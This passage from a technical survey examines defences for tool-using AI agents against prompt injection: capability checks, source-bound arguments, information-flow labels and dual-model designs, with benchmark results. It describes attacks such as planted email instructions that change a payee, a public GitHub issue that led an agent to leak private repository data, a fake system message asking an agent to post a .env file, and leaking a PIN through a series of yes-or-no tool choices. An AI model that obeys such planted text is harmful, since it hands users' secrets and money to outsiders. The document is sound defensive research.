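7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens that the agent holds in the same session.

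The check on sources stops the outsider. AgentCap records which values each source supplied, and the policy's author marks some sources, such as the user's request, as trusted. If the proposed account number appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses it. If Alex typed the number, the engine accepts it, even if it also appears in an email.

The intent check is weaker because the model supplies the intent, and a hijacked model can supply a permitted one. Suresh and Gao use it only to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

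Forbidding certain combinations of access addresses the leak that remained in the previous section, where the assistant could paste the sales figures into a reply. A policy can stop an agent from having access to both confidential data and outside email in one session, though that also rules out any task that needs both. Forbidden combinations can also conflict with the prerequisites for an action. A tool that analyses policies before deployment detected such a conflict in a customer-service policy, which meant that no agent could ever delete a customer.

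An attacker could use the trust score to disrupt work. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and loses 30 per cent with each refused call, so one refusal takes it to 0.56. Each normal action closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap between the score and 1. With the example rule's threshold of 0.8, an email that provoked a single refused call would block payee changes until about 79 normal actions had followed.

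Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. Arrows show the change when they added AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | down 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | down 7.2 points |
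| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | down 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | down 5.9 points |

Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only required the agent to write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from an unlabelled field. The checks added less than a fifth of a millisecond.

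These are single runs, so small differences between them may be noise. More importantly, Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, then froze them before the evaluation. They therefore knew what the users would ask for, an advantage that whoever writes the policy for Alex's office won't have.

### Which text may fill in which field

AgentCap sorts sources into trusted and untrusted, but a source can deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. A supplier's PDF is the right place to find the figures on an invoice and the wrong place to find out where to send them. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, build a system called IntentCap on this distinction. It gives each of four sources its own fields to fill:

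| Source | Fields it may fill |
|---|---|
| The user's request | goal, chosen files, destinations, approvals |
| Workflow instructions, such as a manual | the procedure |
| Tool descriptions | how to call the tool, and which credentials it uses |
| Tool results, files and other observed data | observed values |

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue, a kind of public note, in a named GitHub repository. A model drafts a lease, a short-lived permission for that one issue. Ordinary code then checks each field of the lease. The repository name must match words in the user's request, and the lease must record which words. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to name an attacker's repository, the lease fails the check because that name isn't in the user's request. The check also catches accidental errors, such as an agent mistaking a table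 heading for the repository name.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. To test whether the four-way split of sources mattered, they merged the sources into a single trusted category. The checker then accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. When they merged only two sources at a time, it accepted between 43 and 50 per cent.

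The split clearly works on these recorded events. But a replay can't show whether a live agent would finish its tasks or whether an attacker would find a way around the source labels. Zheng and colleagues leave attack success in complete runs and adaptive attacks to future work. Pasted text is already a difficult case. If Alex copies a supplier's email into the request, the text comes from Alex, but a stranger may have written it. The prototype doesn't let such text fill fields that carry authority.

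### Permissions that shrink after an untrusted read

A program can take tools away as soon as the agent reads something a stranger could have written, instead of tracing each argument to its source. Under the rule from Willison and Bista, for example, a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever wrote what it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns this idea into definitions and theorems, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle/HOL.

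Dongol's capability monitor keeps a set $C$ of tools that the agent may currently use. These are tool names and not object references, so in this report's terms the monitor changes tool exposure during a task. It allows a call to tool $t$ only if $t \in C$, and updates the set as follows:

$$C \to C \cup \text{grant}(v) \quad \text{after a trusted input } v$$

$$C \to C \setminus R \quad \text{after an untrusted read}$$

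Here $R$ is the set of tools to withdraw. The leaky summariser is an agent that looks up a user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and $R$ is empty. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model obeys, the attacker gets the number. The fenced summariser is the same agent with the fetching tool in $R$. Reading the email removes that tool, so the monitor denies the fetch, and the user still gets the summary.

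Defining "secure" is harder than it looks. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. An assistant that tells people when its user is free fails that test while doing its job. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Let $\text{leak}_X(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ mean that an attacker who sends agent $X$ the same content in two runs, one with secrets $\sigma_1$ and the other with $\sigma_2$, can see a difference. The real agent $O$ is relatively secure with respect to the reference $V$ if, for all pairs of secrets,

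$$\text{leak}_O(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \Rightarrow \text{leak}_V(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

The attacker may send the reference agent something different to produce the same leak. The definition therefore allows a planted instruction to extract a calendar that a polite meeting request would also have obtained, but not a password reset code that the plan never sends to anyone.

As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor called the fence permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. The main theorem is that every plan is relatively secure under the fence, however persuasive the untrusted text is. It assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

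Dongol also works through 25 small example agents. These are some of the verdicts:

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools before the first untrusted read | accepted | planted calls fail |
| Withdraw them afterwards | rejected | a planted call can run first |
| Return tools while the old email is still in context | rejected | the model can still obey it |
| Return them in a fresh session | accepted | the email is gone |
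| Limit of one message, used before the read | accepted | no message remains |
| Limit of one message, still unused at the read | rejected | the planted call can use it |
| User approves the next use of a tool | rejected | the planted call can use the approval |
| User approves the exact message | accepted, unless the attacker sees timing | only that message can go out |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | rejected | the model may obey anyway |
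| A separate model without tools drafts the reply | rejected | the draft can quote a secret |
| The same, with labels on private data | accepted, if refusals stay hidden | the monitor also refuses the honest reply |

Calls that only read need checking too, because they can leak secrets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* includes even low-risk reads among the calls that require authorization. In one of Dongol's examples, a planted program reads one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret, and the attacker can see in the server's log which page it read.

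A monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so task completion needs a separate test. The basic definition also doesn't account for how much a leak reveals. If the plan lets an attacker learn whether one guess at a secret is right, an injection that sends the whole secret still satisfies the definition, because for any two secrets some guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules out such an injection.

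The theorems do not apply to Alex's assistant. They cover agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted, whereas Alex's model chooses each call as it goes. They also concern only leaks, and changing a payee leaks nothing. Even when an agent has a fixed plan, an injection can get past the fence by overwriting a value the plan will later send, because the call that sends it is part of the plan.

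A fence would also make the assistant much less useful to Alex. The assistant starts each morning by reading strangers' mail, and it would lose `send_mail` as soon as it did. Dongol notes a similar drawback in a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, in which text on a public repository induced the agent to publish private data in a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files. The fence blocks that pull request, but it also blocks any that the user's own task might have required.

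### When nobody can list the permitted values in advance

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy written before the task can't work for a general-purpose assistant. Its example is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody knows the recipient or the amount when the user makes this request, so a fixed policy must either let the agent pay anyone or prevent the refund.

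Having a model guess the allowed argument values beforehand works poorly. Suresh and Gao ran Progent, in which a model writes the policy for each task, against the same AgentDojo attacks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.6 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9 per cent for AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they limited arguments to values the model anticipated.

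Sapien's policies can refer to results that don't exist yet. A model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and writes a pattern of permitted calls. For the refund it could look like this:

```
list_transactions @ past .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_user_last_week),
           amount = PREDICATE(amount_received))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@ past` saves the list of transactions so that the two predicates can check the payment against it. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, and checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would carry out the attack. This test is harder than trying particular emails because it doesn't depend on how well someone worded them. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Agents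 completed nearly as many tasks as they did without restrictions.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) takes a similar approach. Some arguments must match the user's request or a trusted record, others must come from a named field of a named tool's result, and the agent may choose those that are harmless enough. If Alex asks the assistant to pay the bill in a particular file, the recipient must come from that file, so ToolFence rejects an account number from an email. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2 per cent to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. On AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over several steps that look legitimate, 29.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3 per cent.

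Both systems break ScopeGate's rule that no policy may come from a model. The rule exists because an attacker could corrupt the policy along with the call. But an attacker can't influence a model that never sees the attacker's text, though the model may still misunderstand the user. ScopeGate's ban therefore seems stricter than its argument requires, provided that the tool descriptions are also trustworthy. ToolFence uses only descriptions that the operator has reviewed.

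The argument for the ban applies again where these systems let models make decisions later on. If a user asks Sapien's agent to complete the items on a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy. When a ToolFence agent needs a tool that the original policy left out, a separate model reviews the request and may grant it. The request includes the proposed arguments, which can contain values from an attacker's text.

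Two other systems narrow the model's role. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers five set questions about a call, two of them from the user's request alone, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. An attacker has to produce a combination of wrong answers to get a forbidden call through. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules, which are formally verified before an ordinary program applies them, but verification can't supply a rule that nobody thought of. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another language for such policies, acknowledges the same limit in its own monitor.

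Approving calls one at a time can also miss a task that grows beyond what the user asked for. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recovers from an error by repeating a permitted operation on every account instead of one. Each of those calls may pass its own check. A budget like AgentCap's limits this only if whoever set it knew how many calls the task should take.

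The objection therefore defeats fixed lists of values, but not rules about where a value must come from. Those rules need a request that points to a source. Alex's original request, to go through the mail and deal with anything urgent, points to the whole inbox. Tiffany and colleagues accept that a vague request produces a broad policy that may permit harmful calls. Even a precise request can point to a source that an outsider controls. If Alex says to use the account number in the supplier's latest email, and the outsider wrote that email in the supplier's name, the outsider's number satisfies the rule because it comes from the source Alex chose.

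The program can ask Alex to approve the exact change. Under Dongol's definitions, this is better than asking Alex to approve the tool. Li and colleagues warn that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so a prompt for every email would soon become a formality. Alex is more likely to pay attention to a prompt that appears only when a supplier's account number changes, but would still need a way to find out whose account it is.

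## How do labels on data limit what an agent can leak or be led to do?

AgentCap refuses an account number that appears only in untrusted text, and Dongol's fence removes tools once the agent has read untrusted text. Both depend on knowing where text came from, but neither records who may see it. Information-flow control tracks both. The program that runs the agent labels each piece of data the agent reads, carries the labels over to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks them before each tool call. An integrity label marks who could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label marks who may read it.

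### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) start with two pairs of labels in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Data is either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and either public ($\mathbf{L}$, for low confidentiality) or secret ($\mathbf{H}$, for high). They write $\ell_1 \sqsubseteq \ell_2$ when $\ell_2$ is at least as restrictive as $\ell_1$, so $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{L} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{H}$. Data may flow towards more restrictive labels but not back. For example, the assistant may copy a public web page into a secret file, but not the secret file onto the web page.

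Anything made from two inputs gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{L} \sqcup \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{H}$$

If one of ten emails is untrusted, a summary of all ten is untrusted too. Labels that can be ordered and joined in this way form a lattice, which Dorothy Denning used to describe information flow in 1976.

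In Alex's office, Priya may see the sales figures but Marco may not, so a label that only means "secret" is too coarse. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of people who may read the data. Anyone who reads a text made from two documents learns something about both, so the join of the documents' labels is the intersection of the two sets. An integrity label can be the set of people who could have written the data. Any writer of either document could have influenced the combined text, so the join is the union. As an agent reads more, the set of possible writers grows and the set of permitted readers shrinks.

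The order is partial, meaning that some pairs of labels can't be ranked. {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco} are one such pair, because each allows a reader the other excludes.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 account of the company's prototypes, uses this pair in an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

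$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without asking. In this example, the labels catch a mistake that a helpful model might make even when nobody is attacking it.

The labels also block a harmless reply to Priya. She had no right to read Marco's email, and the program can't determine whether the reply draws on it, so she isn't in the set of permitted readers, {Alex}.

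### From a labelled email to a checked call

Costa and colleagues built their system, FIDES, on these labels. Its basic loop adds some bookkeeping to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The program labels the developer's instructions and Alex's request as trusted and public, unless someone configures it differently.
2. Each tool result arrives with labels that reflect the data the tool read. Separate fields can have separate labels, so an email's timestamp can be trusted while its body is not.
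3. The program adds the result to the context and updates the context's label to the join of the old label and the new one.
4. The model reads the context and proposes a call. The program can't tell which sentences influenced the proposal, so the call and all its arguments take the label of the whole context.
5. A policy engine compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call fails the check, it does not run.
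6. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so a later read will pick it up. The loop then returns to step 3.

Researchers call this taint tracking. Suppose Alex's company treats every email body as untrusted. The context's label then changes like this:

| Latest addition to the context | Integrity | Permitted readers |
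|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | trusted | anyone |
| Priya's email | untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email | untrusted | Alex |

The label never becomes less restrictive during a run, as long as the program carries it over when it condenses a long conversation. An assistant that reads the inbox first thing in the day therefore works under the most restrictive label for the rest of the day. The full version of FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted results in variables that the main model doesn't read. Costa and colleagues also point to a method by Siddiqui and others that works out which messages influenced a response and has the model write it again from those messages alone, so that the new response can have a less restrictive label.

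### Trusted action and permitted flow

Labels do nothing until a policy uses them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name the two policies that FIDES relies on:

- Trusted action: allow the call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. In the strict form used by Costa and colleagues, every argument must be trusted as well.
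- Permitted flow: allow a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data. If the recipients are $R$ and the data's permitted readers are $S$, this means $R \subseteq S$.

The policies can stand alone, or a tool can accept a call that passes either one, or it can require both. Here are four calls that Alex's assistant might propose, with the sales figures in a trusted file that only Alex and Priya may read:

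| Proposed call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email asks for the figures, and the assistant sends them | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| The outsider copies Priya in and asks the assistant to tell her that Alex has approved an invoice | blocked | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Alex asks the assistant to send the figures to Marco, and it has read nothing untrusted | allowed | blocked | allowed | blocked |
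| Alex asks the assistant to send the figures to Priya, and it has read nothing untrusted | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Permitted flow limits what a prompt injection can achieve but doesn't prevent it. No data reaches anyone who isn't allowed to see it, but in the second row Priya still gets a false message from Alex's account. Permitted flow also doesn't restrict `update_payee`, which can send money to a thief without revealing a secret. Tools like that need the trusted-action policy.

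In the third row, the trusted action policy lets Alex share the figures with someone new. Deliberately widening the set of people who may read data is called declassification, and it is robust if an attacker can't trigger it. Costa and colleagues reason that a release from a trusted context can be presumed intentional. But they also point out that models misread their users even when all the data is trusted, and the policy can't distinguish Alex's decision to include Marco from a mistake by the model.

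One of Microsoft's own examples, a policy for posting to a channel in its chat program Teams, has this difficulty. The policy allows a post if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise asks the user. Applied to Alex's mail, it would catch the leak to Marco only if at least one of the two emails counted as untrusted. If the company labelled its employees' mail as trusted, the policy would allow the figures to be sent. Kolluri and colleagues use the same either-or rule for tools that send data out. Because the rule doesn't check who may read the content when the context is trusted, it protects against attackers better than against accidents.

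When a call fails its policy, the program can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues compare two ways of asking, using a harmless email that lists ten jobs, each of which needs a consequential call. If the agent reads the email as untrusted, the user has to approve all ten calls. If the user instead endorses the email, its label rises to trusted and the agent does all ten jobs without asking again. The user has to read the email carefully before endorsing it, because endorsement would also authorise a planted eleventh job. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent one-click way to declassify private information. Whether it is right to reveal such information depends on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each call that would reveal it.

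### Secrets that escape through the choice of action

Costa and colleagues prove that the loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of all the data that the tools can reach, and write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if their public parts are identical. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the calls that the agent made in a run that started from $d_1$. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such $d_2$,

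$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

In other words, replaying the agent's actual calls with different secrets must leave the same data in public places. A call that copies the sales figures onto a public web page fails this test, because different figures would produce a different page.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, even though a different secret might have led the agent to make different calls. Suppose a supplier invites Alex to a meeting, and a confidential memo says whether the company will renew that supplier's contract. The assistant reads the memo, then calls `accept_invite` if the company will renew and `decline_invite` if it won't. Neither tool takes any text, so permitted flow has nothing to compare. Replaying `accept_invite` with a different memo still accepts the invitation, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. But the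 supplier still learns the decision through an implicit flow, meaning that the agent's choice of action reveals the secret.

One such choice reveals one bit, but an attacker could plant an instruction to make a series of them, and 14 yes-or-no choices are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. The trusted-action policy prevents this for any tool the company has classed as consequential, but the leak is still possible through calls that someone judged harmless.

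Noninterference, under which nothing public may depend on a secret, would rule out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues explain that enforcing it would mean that once a program makes a call that may read secret data, it must forbid every later call that may write somewhere public. Alex's assistant could not read one private email and then confirm a delivery date with a supplier, even if the two were unrelated. Most office work consists of reading something private and then communicating with someone, so Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, which TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, also uses.

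The proof leaves out timing and the size of network messages. It also assumes the labels are correct, so it doesn't protect a secret that a tool wrongly labels as public.

### Finer tracking of what influenced a call

Once the agent reads a single untrusted email, FIDES's basic loop treats all the agent's later actions as untrusted. Two systems from 2026 try to identify which parts of a tool call the untrusted text influenced.

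Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls the underlying failure "authority laundering". Text that should serve only as evidence ends up choosing, approving or triggering an action. The system, CXI, splits a call into parts that need separate permission. Take a coding agent that reads a log of automatic tests, in which an attacker may have planted text. The log says which file failed, and the agent proposes a repair:

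- The file's path may come from the log. Trusted code checks that the path lies inside the project and issues a typed release, which is valid only for the `file_path` field. Nothing in the log can fill the field that records whether someone approved the change, even if the log contains the word "approved".
- The content of the repair also depends on the log, as it must. CXI computes the exact change that the repair would make to the project, and a validator has to authorise that change.
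- The call itself needs a single-use permission that covers whether it happens, when, and how often the agent may retry. A line in the log can't cause a second attempt.
- The agent may quote the log in a comment. The quotation stays untrusted, and any other program that reads it later has to treat it that way.

CXI ties these permissions to a digest of one exact action, so any change after the check voids them. Unlike AgentCap, which looks up where a value appears, CXI checks what influenced the choice of that value. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if the log led the model to pick that tool, the name counts as coming from the log. To keep such influence out, the reference design generates each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted data and releases valid for that field. When another company hosts the model, operators can't inspect how it computes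 its answers, so one model call extracts typed facts from the untrusted text, and other calls fill in the protected fields without seeing that text.

Models often proposed unauthorised actions, but none got past CXI in any of the experiments. As with ScopeGate, any gate without bugs should achieve this when tested against its own rules. When Santos-Grueiro gave models a choice between an authorised and an unauthorised action, self-hosted models chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 trials and hosted models in 85 of 400. In 400 coding episodes, agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 ended in output that the program couldn't parse, 61 in a proposed change that wasn't authorised, and 35 in a change that ran but didn't complete the task.

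The audit of those rules is more informative about what adopting CXI would involve. The policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected. A first review found 18 faults, half of them high-severity. The faults included payloads that could change a system's behaviour but nobody had listed as such, and approvals given in natural language. These policies were for CXI's own evaluation, and a company writing its first set would probably make more mistakes.

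Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, record influence as a graph. Each piece of data and each call is a point, and lines show which data went into which call. PACE links a new argument to earlier data by comparing their values, and also recognises a fixed set of re-encodings. Before each call it runs two checks:

1. Path confinement looks for a route from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect of the call, and then for the cheapest set of links that would sever every such route. Often the only link it can cut is the last one, which means blocking the call.
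2. Effect verification works out what the call would do and compares that with a grant derived only from the user's authenticated request. The grant limits the purpose, the resources, the arguments and the budget, among other things.

The researchers tested the checks separately and together on 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B to find out which check was responsible for the results. AgentDyn and PASB are two other benchmarks of attacks on agents. The full system also includes a third component, which adapts how PACE carries out its decisions.

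| | No defence | Path confinement only | Effect verification only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 37.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 25.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed | 66.7% | 0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB: attacks that succeeded | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
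| PASB: tasks completed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Path confinement, which tracks influence, made the agents nearly useless when used alone. Once an agent has read anything untrusted, most of its later actions can be traced back to that content, and the graph doesn't show whether the user wanted them. Effect verification checks this by comparing the call with the user's request, and it stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The full system works because effect verification can restore a call that path confinement has blocked.

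PACE's guarantee that it severs every recorded route holds only without that repair, in a stricter configuration where a blocked call stays blocked. All the experiments used the permissive configuration. Even in the strict one, the guarantee covers only routes that appear in the graph, and PACE misses data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

Across eight benchmarks and three models, the permissive configuration nevertheless had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14 others. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the most effective type of attack against gpt-5.6-luna succeeded every time without a defence and 8.1 per cent of the time with PACE, while task completion fell from 73.8 to 72.1 per cent. Task completion fell by no more than three points on any full benchmark, but it halved on the smaller AgentDyn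 sample in the table.

### Labels in GitHub's and Microsoft's software

The Microsoft account describes a prompt injection that researchers demonstrated in 2025 against coding assistants connected to GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. An attacker opened an issue (a bug report) in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. When a developer's agent handled the issue, it used the developer's access to fetch the private material and posted it where anyone could read it.

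Labels stop this at the last step, when the agent tries to post the private material publicly. The issue is labeled public and untrusted, and the material from the other repository is labeled private. Once the agent has read both, its context is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy forbids posting to a public channel from such a context. An agent that has read only the public issue can still reply to it.

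For this to work, the labels have to travel between programs. These agents reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools on other servers. Microsoft puts the labels in `_meta`, a metadata field in MCP messages, so older programs can ignore them. One label can cover a whole message, and individual fields can have their own. A server can also send a policy with each tool's description. The Teams policy, for instance, looks up who is currently in the channel before it decides.

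As of June 2026, three products had some support for this:

| Software | What it does with labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server | labels tool results by whether the repository is public or private | off unless the user requests it in a header |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | keeps one label for the context and checks selected GitHub tools | experimental; no other MCP servers |
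| Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents | tracks labels, enforces policies and can hide untrusted text from the main model | experimental; Python only |

The GitHub server supplies labels but doesn't enforce them. Enforcement is left to a separate service, according to the documentation for the code that defines the labels (*ifc*, pkg.go.dev, 2026). An agent that ignores the labels is as exposed as before. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that send none, but someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels, and choose or write a policy for it.

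The Agent Framework's documentation, also from Microsoft, describes a similar attack. A public issue contains a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and post its contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, which makes the context private, but then blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. If the issue had told the agent to overwrite a file, the framework would have blocked that because the context was untrusted. Neither block depends on the model detecting the attack.

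If a tool's developer forgets to label its output, the framework treats the output as untrusted and public. This default is secure for integrity but not for confidentiality, where "public" is the least protective label, although the documentation describes it as secure by default. If the developer in the example had forgotten to label the output of the tool that reads files, the framework would have treated the passwords as public, and the limit on comments would not have blocked them.

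GitHub had already taken narrower measures. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking MCP calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as credentials, and blocking by default any calls that contain them. Such a scanner recognises a password but would probably miss an unannounced product plan, whereas a label on the repository that holds them covers both. In December, GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode that restricts content posted in public repositories by untrusted contributors.

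After Microsoft's account appeared, GitHub (2026) announced that the MCP version due on 28 July would no longer use sessions, the continuing connections between an agent and a server. This shouldn't affect the labels, because each message carries its own and the agent's program keeps the running total. GitHub's list of the main changes includes scaling, extensions and faster connections, but not the standard for labels that Microsoft plans to agree on with the MCP community.

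### Is a private repository a trusted source?

The GitHub server labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. The rule for public repositories is cautious because it marks even the developer's own code as untrusted. The rule for private repositories assumes that limiting who can read content also limits who could have written it, which isn't necessarily true.

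There are practical reasons to label a private repository's content as trusted. Strangers can't open issues there, and an agent that works only on private repositories can finish without interruption. If the content were labeled untrusted, the agent would lose the right to take consequential actions as soon as it opened the first file, and its user would have to keep approving its calls.

But people inside a private repository bring in text from outside, such as customers' bug reports and other people's code. Santos-Grueiro counts documentation, test logs and software package descriptions among the things an attacker may be able to write, and a private repository can contain all of them. The example code in the Agent Framework's documentation is stricter than the GitHub server. It labels every issue as untrusted, even in private repositories, with the comment that the developer does not control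 the people who write issues.

A planted instruction does more harm under a trusted label than it would with no labels, because the label causes the system to treat it as trustworthy. The policy that stopped the GitHub attack forbids public posts from a context that is both untrusted and private. If the instruction sits in a private repository, the context is trusted and private, so that policy lets the agent publish the repository's contents. The either-or rule for the Teams channel would also allow this, as a deliberate release.

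Untrusted text can also gain a trusted label when an agent saves it in a private repository. If an agent reads a public issue and saves a summary of it there, the summary would stay untrusted in the loop that Costa and colleagues describe. The GitHub server instead labels data by repository, so the next agent to read the summary will receive it as trusted unless a policy prevents the first agent from saving it.

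Labelling each item by its author would be more accurate, and lockdown mode shows that GitHub can already tell some contributors from others. A maintainer's comments in a public repository could then count as trusted, and a new contractor's comments in a private one could count as untrusted. This approach would still mislabel a stranger's bug report pasted in by a trusted colleague, because GitHub records who posted the text, not who wrote it.

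## How can an agent use untrusted text without being steered by it?

In FIDES's basic loop, one email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, so the trusted-action policy blocks every later consequential call, even those unrelated to the email. One way to avoid this is to keep the email away from the model that chooses the calls.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes Alex's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and designers should assume that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If Alex asks for a summary of the latest email:

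1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller replaces the name with the summary on Alex's screen.

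An instruction in the email may take over the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text. Willison lets the controller pass this text to the privileged model only if the controller can check that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model's text still reaches the user, and could persuade Alex to paste private data into an attacker's website.

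Hiding untrusted text from the privileged model prevents a tool hijack but not parameter manipulation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a privileged model that has a quarantined model find an email address in untrusted text, then sends a message to whatever address is in the variable. The privileged model decides to send the message, but an attacker who wrote the text can choose the recipient. If a quarantined model drafts a reply, the draft can also contain private data or new instructions aimed at Alex's colleagues.

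### Variables that keep their labels

Costa and colleagues address this in the full version of FIDES by keeping a label on every variable. It works like this:

1. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label of each field with the label of the context. A field that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive goes straight in, so the model can still see an email's trusted timestamp.
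2. The program stores any other field in a variable, along with its label, and shows the model only the variable's name. The context's label doesn't change.
3. The model can use the name as an argument in a tool call. Just before the call, the program swaps in the real value, and the policy engine checks that value's label.
4. To work something out from hidden text, the model calls `query_llm`. A quarantined model answers the question, and the program stores the answer in a new labelled variable.
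5. To see a value for itself, the model calls `inspect`. The value enters the context, which takes on the value's label.

TACIT's `Classified` wrapper keeps secrets from the model in a similar way, whereas FIDES mainly uses variables to keep untrusted text from it.

The call and its arguments now have separate labels. A policy can insist that the model chose `send_message` and the recipient in a trusted context, while letting the body of the message contain untrusted text. Under this looser form of the trusted-action policy, the assistant can forward Alex's latest three emails to Priya with two calls, here adapted from the FIDES paper:

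```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="Priya", message=#read_emails_0)
```

To send her a summary instead, it needs the quarantined model:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Summarise these emails", input=#read_emails_0)
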